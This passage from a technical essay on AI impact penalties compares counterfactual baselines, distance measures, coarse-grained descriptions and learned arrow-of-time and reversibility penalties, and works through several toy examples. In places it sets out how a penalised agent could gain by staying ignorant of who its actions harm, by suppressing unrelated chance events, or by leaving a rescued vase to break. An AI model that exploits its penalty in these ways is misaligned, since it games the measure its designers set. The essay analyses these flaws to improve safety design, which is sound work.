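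The penalty therefore depends on what the agent knows. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this an advantage, because an effect the agent can't predict is more likely to be accidental than planned. But it can also give the agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a factory agent releases a poison that it knows will kill exactly one of a town's 1,000 residents, none of whom would otherwise die that day, but it doesn't know which one. If the list records whether each resident survives, the largest change in any one variable is 0.001, but it would be 1 if the agent found out who the victim would be. If the list also includes the number of deaths, the largest change is 1 either way, so whether ignorance lowers the penalty depends on which variables the designer picked.

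Lindner and colleagues have two further doubts about coarse variables. Chaos can show up in them too, since the weather is a coarse variable. And an advanced system may need to change how it represents the world to predict it better, in which case the designer no longer controls how fine the description is. A designer could calculate the penalty with a separate, fixed model, but the agent might then predict harms that the model can't, and the penalty would not include them.

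### The same luck or fresh luck

The earlier baselines compare two histories rather than two forecasts, so if the world contains chance events, the designer has to decide whether the same ones occur in both histories.

Suppose a walker stands at 0. The agent can move it one step forward, hold it at 0, or leave it alone (the noop). Unless it is held, the walker then takes a random step of −1, 0 or +1, each with probability 1/3.

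| How the designer compares the two worlds | Agent moves it forward | Agent does nothing | Agent holds it at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, same random step in both | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Average gap, separate random steps | 11/9 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| Total variation distance | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

With the same random step, a walker that the agent has moved is always one place ahead. With separate steps, there are nine equally likely pairs of positions, and their gaps add up to 11 if the agent moved the walker and to 8 if it did nothing. The walker ends at 0, 1 or 2 if the agent moved it and at −1, 0 or 1 if it did not. These two distributions share two-thirds of their probability, so the total variation distance is 1/3.

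Separate steps make a bad penalty because they penalize the agent 8/9 for doing nothing. A footnote in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the result as a mixture of impact and environmental randomness. This penalty also brings back interference, which inaction baselines were supposed to remove. The agent gets a smaller penalty for holding the walker still than for leaving it alone, so it has a reason to suppress chance events unrelated to its task.

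Using the same chance events in both histories prevents this. Richens and colleagues prove that their measure of harm is always zero for the default action, because the actual and counterfactual outcomes are then the same. Sharing chance events also makes effects easier to detect. The designer can see from a single pair of histories that the agent moved the walker by one place. With separate random steps, the difference can be anything from −1 to 3, so the designer has to average many pairs.

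*Look Back* (2026) uses this advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning, with a learned counterfactual model that helps separate an action's effects from luck. Two standard training methods quickly got worse as the experimenters made the environment more random. The method with the counterfactual model did best and used 75% fewer interactions with the environment.

For an impact penalty, however, shared luck has two drawbacks. It brings back the breakfast problem, because if the air and the voter's brain start in exactly the same state in both histories, the apricots do decide the election. It may also be impossible to tell which random steps in the two histories count as the same. For example, a hidden die could move a walker by r if the agent has left it alone, but by −r if the agent has moved it. Anyone watching many walkers would see the same frequencies as before, but the gap would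 now be 3 when r is −1 and 1 when r is 0 or +1, so the average would be 5/3 instead of 1.

Repeated trials could never distinguish these two mechanisms by the walker's positions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) faces this difficulty because its measure of harm, which is based on shared luck, can't be calculated from observational data without further assumptions. In the toy universe of Ebtekar and Hutter, the hidden digits would show which mechanism was at work, but an observer who sees only coarse states can't read them. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) describes this as a "gauge-like freedom" to rearrange the hidden states, and even their laws, in any way that leaves the coarse behaviour unchanged.

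Logicians also disagree about whether a counterfactual should keep the actual outcomes of chance events. Suppose someone tossed a coin and it came up heads. Under a definition by the philosopher Sander Beckers, "had the coin been tossed, it would have come up heads" is true. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) treats it as false, and warns against using Beckers's version to make policy. A government that did so might decide its diplomatic relations by tossing a coin because the last toss turned out well. Beckers's version seems to suit an investigator who wants to know what an AI did in one particular incident, including the effects of luck. The 2023 paper's version seems to suit a penalty that shapes future behaviour, because the penalty should depend on what the behaviour tends to cause.

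### Measuring the distance between distributions

Comparing distributions avoids having to match up random steps, but total variation doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. It would be 1 whether the agent moved the walker 100 places or a million. The earth mover's distance accounts for this by treating each distribution as a pile of earth and measuring how much earth someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. For the walker it gives 1, 0 and 2/3, the same numbers as shared luck, without matching up random steps.

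Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, used this distance to test agents in a chaotic world. Their levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, and some levels contain "spawners" that create new life at random. A single untouched copy of such a level is a poor baseline because two untouched copies can end up quite different. They therefore ran the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished, and did the same for a copy the agent had never entered. They recorded how often each square held each type of cell and calculated the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies.

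Even then, two samples without an agent differed by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley used the method only to score agents after training and left open which baseline is best for training. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities in the penalty itself but knew of no one who had done so.

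Any comparison of distributions can also miss a deliberate harm. Suppose a hospital draws lots to decide which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug, and an agent swaps the names after the draw. Before the draw, each patient still has a 50% chance of getting the dose, so the distance between the distributions is zero. Yet in every run the agent takes the dose from the patient who won it. The comparison detects this only if it starts after the draw, when the result is already part of both worlds' past. The choice of branch point therefore also determines which chance events the two worlds share.

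### Whether physics selects a description

Ebtekar and Hutter's toy universe has a forward causal structure only if we ignore the hidden digits. But even a simple system can have several descriptions with such a structure, so this doesn't show that physics itself picks out the right one. For a walker that takes random steps of −1, 0 or +1, we could record its position, its distance from 0, or only whether its position is odd or even. In each case the present value alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. An even position, for example, stays even with probability 1/3 and becomes odd with probability 2/3.

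Grouping the positions in pairs, 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, doesn't work like this, because the next pair depends on which member of the present pair the walker is on, and earlier pairs help us guess that. Physics therefore gives a reason to avoid some groupings, but we still have to choose among the other descriptions, and the choice affects how large a change we measure. If an agent carries the walker from +3 to −3, the walker's position changes by six, but its distance from 0 stays the same, and so does whether its position is odd or even.

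The description can even affect the direction of time. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, imagines a box of moving balls. The balls that start in the right half are painted yellow. They soon spread through the box, so for anyone who sees only yellow balls, entropy rises. If the balls that end up in the left half are painted red instead, then for anyone who sees only red balls, entropy rises in the opposite direction of time, even though the motion is the same.

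Rovelli denies that this makes entropy a matter of opinion, since a cup of tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. The relevant variables are those through which a system physically interacts with its surroundings. A cylinder of air with one ordinary piston interacts through its volume. If it instead has two pistons with filters, one for oxygen and one for nitrogen, the mixture of gases also matters. He conjectures that the universe's low-entropy past reflects the particular variables through which we interact with it.

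The point about interaction helps a designer even if that conjecture is wrong. Hands, eyes and floors respond to whether a vase is whole, not to the position of a single atom in it. But a trading program reacts to price changes that last a millisecond, which no person would notice. Physics can describe both kinds of interaction, but it doesn't determine which a penalty should protect.

Another approach is to use a formula to choose the description. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed picking the one with the most effective information, which roughly measures how precisely setting the present state determines the next one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports the criticism that this rule can pick a distorted description, because it doesn't check whether the coarse description reproduces the behaviour of the fine one. Instead of picking a single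 scale, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) adds up the causal contributions of many scales, and finds that many groupings contribute nothing or lose causal power. Even a perfect formula of this type would select variables that are good for prediction, so it could leave out a vase that people may care about but that predicts very little.

### Coarse changes with several physical meanings

The same change in a coarse variable can happen in physically different ways. In the block of flats, suppose the AI lowers the average temperature of two flats by one degree. Each degree of cooling gives a frail tenant three extra days of illness a year and doesn't affect a healthy one.

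| How the average falls by one degree | Extra days of illness per tenant |
|---|---|
| Both flats are one degree colder | 1.5 |
| Only the healthy tenant's flat is colder, by two degrees | 0 |
| Only the frail tenant's flat is colder, by two degrees | 3 |

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves when such a change has a definite effect in linear models like this one. If someone can alter each flat separately, the effect is definite only when every flat responds in the same way. If the heating can only raise or lower all the flats together, the effect is always definite. A baseline of "an average of 19 °C" is therefore incomplete until the designer specifies what the system can control.

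*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out another ambiguity in setting an average temperature. We could fix the temperature of each flat, so that opening a window no longer affects it, or we could let the flats keep responding to windows and require only that their average equals the chosen value.

Even the direction of influence can depend on which actions are available, as in the Hamiltonian models described earlier. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers a system with two parts, where X influences Y in the first part and Y influences X in the second. Someone who can act only on the first part will find that the average of X over both parts affects the average of Y. Someone who can act only on the second will find that the average of Y affects the average of X.

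### Matching concepts to physical states

According to *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, the hard part of defining counterfactuals is matching human concepts to physical reality. The essay supposes that we had solved this and knew, for every physical state of the world, how likely a person would be to describe it in each possible way. Given a prior probability for each state, we could then infer which states a description probably refers to. For the rainy picnic, we would make the change in the person's mental model and then look up the physical states that match the result.

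An impact penalty would then use a range of worlds that people would describe as ones where the robot stood still, instead of one exact world. But according to the essay, the matching would probably contain many accidental details of how human brains evolved and learned, so the definition would be complicated.

*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* is more optimistic about how much the world contributes. Replacing the resistor in a circuit with a different one changes the current if the voltage is fixed, and the voltage if the current is fixed. Both are facts about circuits. Which what-if questions to ask is mainly our choice, but some questions belong together because a little information is enough to answer them all. A few numbers per component are enough to answer every question about voltages and currents, but not to determine whether the number of protons in a wire is divisible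 by three.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a concept is sure to carry over from one model of the world to another if it meets two conditions. We must be able to learn it from either of two separate pieces of evidence alone, and once we know it, neither piece gives us any more information about the other. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions when the evidence is two distant regions of the gas. Any other model that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the two pieces of evidence are related must then include the information in the concept. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

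"Broken" meets only one of these conditions. Photographs of a smashed vase from the left and from the right each show that it is broken, but they also share information about where the shards lie. One of the theorems still applies because it requires only that each photograph show whether the vase is broken. So any model that fully explains how the two photographs are related must include that fact, even if an AI built the model and has no word for "broken".

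This is encouraging for vases, but less so for concepts such as trust or dignity, which a single piece of evidence seldom reveals. The theorem also doesn't show where to find the information inside the AI's model. The same photographs reveal the colour of the floor, the time of day and the dust on the shelf just as reliably, so the designer still has to choose the vase as the thing to protect.

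## Penalising irreversible change without a counterfactual baseline

A designer might be able to penalise an agent for breaking the vase without mentioning vases explicitly. Vases break and don't mend, so in recordings of a room, states with more broken vases tend to come later. A program could learn this pattern and penalise the agent for each step that moves the world towards states that tend to come later. The program wouldn't compare the actual world with an alternative one, so the designer wouldn't have to choose a branch point or say what counts as doing nothing.

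*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea, which Lindner and colleagues list as an alternative to impact penalties. It is the most direct known attempt to replace the baseline with the direction of time.

### How the learned arrow works

The method gives every state s a number h(s). It trains h on recorded runs so that h rises as much as possible, on average, from each state to the next. A second term in the training, with weight λ, stops h from growing without limit. The agent's reward at each step is then

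r_t − β · max(h(s_t) − h(s_{t−1}), 0)

The agent pays when h rises and gets nothing back when h falls.

In the paper's simplest example, a system has two states. From either state, it moves next to state 2 with probability α and to state 1 with probability 1 − α. Half the runs start in each state. If α is 0.9, moving from 1 to 2 is much more likely than moving back. The changes in h during a run add up to its last value minus its first. Since 90% of runs end in state 2 and 50% start there, the average net change is 0.4 × [h(2) − h(1)]. If the second term penalises the squared size of h, the best choice is h(1) = −0.4/λ and h(2) = 0.4/λ. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.8β/λ for moving from 1 to 2 and none for moving back. At α = 0.5, the two values of h are equal and neither move is penalised.

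When training penalises the size of h, a one-way chain of four states gets values of h proportional to −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the middle step carries no penalty even though nothing can undo it. Rahaman and colleagues therefore also use a term that penalises the squared change in h at each step. If a breakage raises h by x, the training objective changes by x − λx², which is largest at x = 1/(2λ). The same trade-off applies to the next breakage, so h rises by the same amount each time, and breaking a hundred vases is penalised about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

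### What the experiments found

Rahaman and colleagues trained h on runs of random actions in several simulated worlds.

| World | What can happen in it | How h changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vases on a 7 × 7 grid | The agent destroys any vase it walks into | Rose by roughly the same amount with each vase and stayed level otherwise |
| Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle | The agent can push boxes but not pull them | Rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall |
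| Tomato plants on a 7 × 7 grid | Each plant loses 2% of its full moisture per step unless the agent waters it | Rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one |
| A car in a valley, with friction | The car rolls down and comes to rest | Was highest for a car at rest at the bottom |

They trained h on 4,096 runs of 128 steps in the vase world, then tested it there as a penalty. The agent earned 1 point for each step towards a goal, lost 1 for each step away and lost 0.1 for every step it took. It lost 10 more if it ran out of time after 30 steps, and 4 more whenever h jumped past a threshold. Over 100 evaluation episodes at each stage of training, the agent broke fewer vases with the penalty than without it, but reached the goal less often. Each square had an even chance of starting with a vase, and a clear route wasn't guaranteed, so some of those failures may have happened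 because the agent avoided breaking vases. Because the penalty was all or nothing, the test doesn't show whether an agent would treat breaking many vases as worse than breaking one.

A further test added distractions to the agent's view. Random static did little harm. A clock was worse, because h learned to track it and rose by a constant amount at every step. An agent with a clock in view would therefore be penalised just for letting time pass, unless a threshold removed the penalty.

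Rahaman and colleagues also compared h with a known physical arrow of time. They simulated particles that jitter at random in a bowl-shaped energy landscape. The free energy of a cloud of such particles is their average energy minus a constant times the entropy of their positions, and Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto proved that it can only fall. The average of −h over the cloud followed the free energy closely, after they had fitted its scale and offset.

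This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two steadily falling curves will look alike after such a fit. The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose h was trained on particles that rolled in from the rim, so it is highest at the bottom of the bowl. If we release a tight cloud of particles at the bottom, its free energy falls as it spreads outwards, but the average of −h rises.

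### Where the arbitrary choice returns

The recordings have to come from an agent following some policy. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a skilled mender, whole pots come after broken ones, so h would rise with each repair and an agent would be penalised for mending. Averaging over every possible policy would solve this, since very few policies mend pots, but nobody can compute that average for an interesting environment. Rahaman and colleagues settle for random actions, which are too uncoordinated to repair anything.

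*ICLR Rebuttals*, a set of replies to a conference's reviewers, describes h as what the environment "wants" to do "if left to its own devices". It also calls the use of recordings from other policies perhaps the most important issue left open. Random action is a default, much like the noop. How a random robot behaves depends on its list of commands, so splitting "lift" into a hundred grips would change its behaviour and could change h. The robot may also never open the cupboard where the glasses are, in which case h is learned without any examples of them breaking.

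The starting states matter too. In the two-state example, we can keep α at 0.9 and change only where the runs begin.

| Runs that start in state 2 | Runs that end in state 2 | h(2) − h(1) | Move that costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.8/λ | From 1 to 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | Neither |
| 100% | 90% | −0.2/λ | From 2 to 1 |

Rahaman and colleagues point out the middle case, in which a system that starts in equilibrium has no arrow. The same formula gives the last row, where the arrow reverses although the system behaves exactly as before.

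So h rises with breakage in the vase world partly because every run starts with the vases whole. Ebtekar and Hutter's toy universe also got its direction from a special starting condition. In the vase world, the designer provides that condition by resetting the room before each run. The starting states of the recordings therefore affect which changes the method penalises, even though it doesn't compare the agent's world with its own starting state.

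The environment also has to lose information. A ball bouncing around a frictionless billiard table is as likely to make any movement as its reverse, so h is flat. When Rahaman and colleagues removed friction from the car in the valley, h became almost constant and about ten times smaller. They explain that a pendulum slows in their simulation only because its description leaves out the microscopic motion that causes friction. With a complete enough description, the arrow would disappear, so the designer still has to decide how finely to describe the world.

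### The vase on the belt again

A reviewer asked whether the method could solve the test worlds of Krakovna and colleagues. Rahaman and colleagues said they would look into it, and noted that their method, unlike an inaction baseline, needs no model of the environment. We can work out from the penalty formula how the method should behave in those worlds.

Suppose β is 0.5, lifting the vase earns 50 points, and h rises by 1 when the vase breaks and is otherwise constant. An agent that never touches the vase loses 0.5 points when it breaks, even though the agent didn't cause the break. An agent that lifts the vase and leaves it safe gets 50 points. One that lifts it and then puts it back gets 49.5, because the vase then breaks. The agent therefore has no reason to put the vase back, whatever the value of β.

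Penalising the agent for breakage it didn't cause helps here but does harm in the Sushi world. Eating a dish is irreversible, so h rises when the person eats, and the agent again has a reason to interfere if h treats taking the dish off the belt as a smaller change. The tomato results support this, since h rose as the plants dried even though the agent did nothing. In that case the designer wants the agent to water the plants, but h can't distinguish a plant that needs water from a dish that somebody wants to eat.

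One repair is to penalise the agent only if h is higher than it would have been had the agent done nothing since deployment. When the person eats the sushi, h is the same in both worlds, so there is no penalty. Rescuing a vase makes h lower than in the inaction world, so there is again no penalty and the agent needn't put the vase back. If the agent leaves a door open and the wind breaks a vase, it is penalised, but it can avoid this by closing the door. No known work tests this combination. It gets all three cases right, but only by bringing back the initial inaction baseline, along with the branch point and the noop, and turning the learned arrow into a deviation measure.

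### Irreversible change and harm

Even a perfect measure of irreversibility would not measure harm.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Stealing a wallet | Breaking a vase |
| Harmless or good | Moving a chair | Cooking an egg for someone's breakfast |

A thief can put a wallet back, so the theft is reversible even if the thief never returns it. In recordings of random movements, a wallet might go from a drawer to a bag about as often as from a bag to a drawer. In that case h would stay level, and a robot could steal the wallet without penalty even though the owner loses the money.

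Krakovna and colleagues would let the task reward outweigh the penalty for breaking the egg, as they do for an omelette. That is harder if breaking an egg and breaking a vase carry the same penalty, as they may well do here. In the four-state chain, every one-way step raises h by the same amount. Nothing in the training makes a valuable object count more than a cheap one, so a β high enough to protect an heirloom could also stop the robot from making breakfast.

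Designers sometimes want an irreversible change. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) observe in *There Is No Turning Back* that an irreversible step can permanently remove a risk; vaccination is a plausible example. In Sokoban, pushing a box against a wall usually ruins the level, but sometimes the target is beside the wall and the agent has to push the box there to win.

### Later methods

Grinsztajn and colleagues objected that a random agent may never see the interesting parts of an environment. They dropped h and trained a neural network on the learning agent's own recordings to predict which of two observations came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method treats the step between them as irreversible. One version penalises such steps and another blocks them.

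In a small world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with the blocking version learned more slowly but reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training. The network in this test had learned from random runs. Another agent, trained with the penalty, consistently solved a set of 1,000 Sokoban levels.

Learning from the agent's own behaviour creates a different bias. If a robot always visits the kitchen before the hall, the network may conclude that the hall can't lead back to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent's behaviour being varied and changing over time. They prove that if the agent takes every action with probability at least p, and K moves can undo a step, the step's estimated reversibility is at least p^K/2. But one push in their Sokoban example takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the agent chooses each of four moves a quarter of the time, the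 guaranteed minimum is about 3 in 100 billion, practically the same as for an irreversible push. The network's estimates were nevertheless accurate in the Sokoban tests.

Other researchers have used reversibility mainly to keep agents from getting stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to check whether an agent's current state is irreversible. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) record how often an agent returns to the same state within K steps of an action. Their method penalises actions with low return rates and restores the previous state when an action goes much worse than expected. In a standard test where an agent walks along a cliff edge, falls dropped by more than 99.8% and average reward rose by 55%. However, most of the benefit came from restoring the previous state, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a robot that has broken a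 vase. The return rate would also fail as a measure beside a moving belt if the state description includes the belt's position. The exact state might not recur within K steps, so standing still would look as irreversible as any other action.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) identify a problem for any method based on the order of events. Once an object has fallen to the floor and come to rest, each moment looks like the next, so a network that classifies order can't distinguish a harmless pause from permanent loss. They instead save the exact state of the simulator, search for a way back to the task's starting states, and then restore the saved state. They label a state irreversible if the search fails, although a failed search doesn't prove that there is no way back. The label depends explicitly on the starting states, as the oldest baseline does, rather than on recordings.

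One of their experiments also shows that an irreversible change may not be the agent's responsibility. A simulated robot arm faced a cube that was already sliding towards the edge of a table, and the arm couldn't reach round to block it. In the hardest setting, a learned detector was very good at predicting which cubes would fall, but about 95% fell whether the arm had no safety system, a learned one or one with access to the simulator's own labels. A penalty on irreversible change would penalise the arm for every cube that fell. To avoid this, the designer has to know what would have happened if the arm had acted differently.
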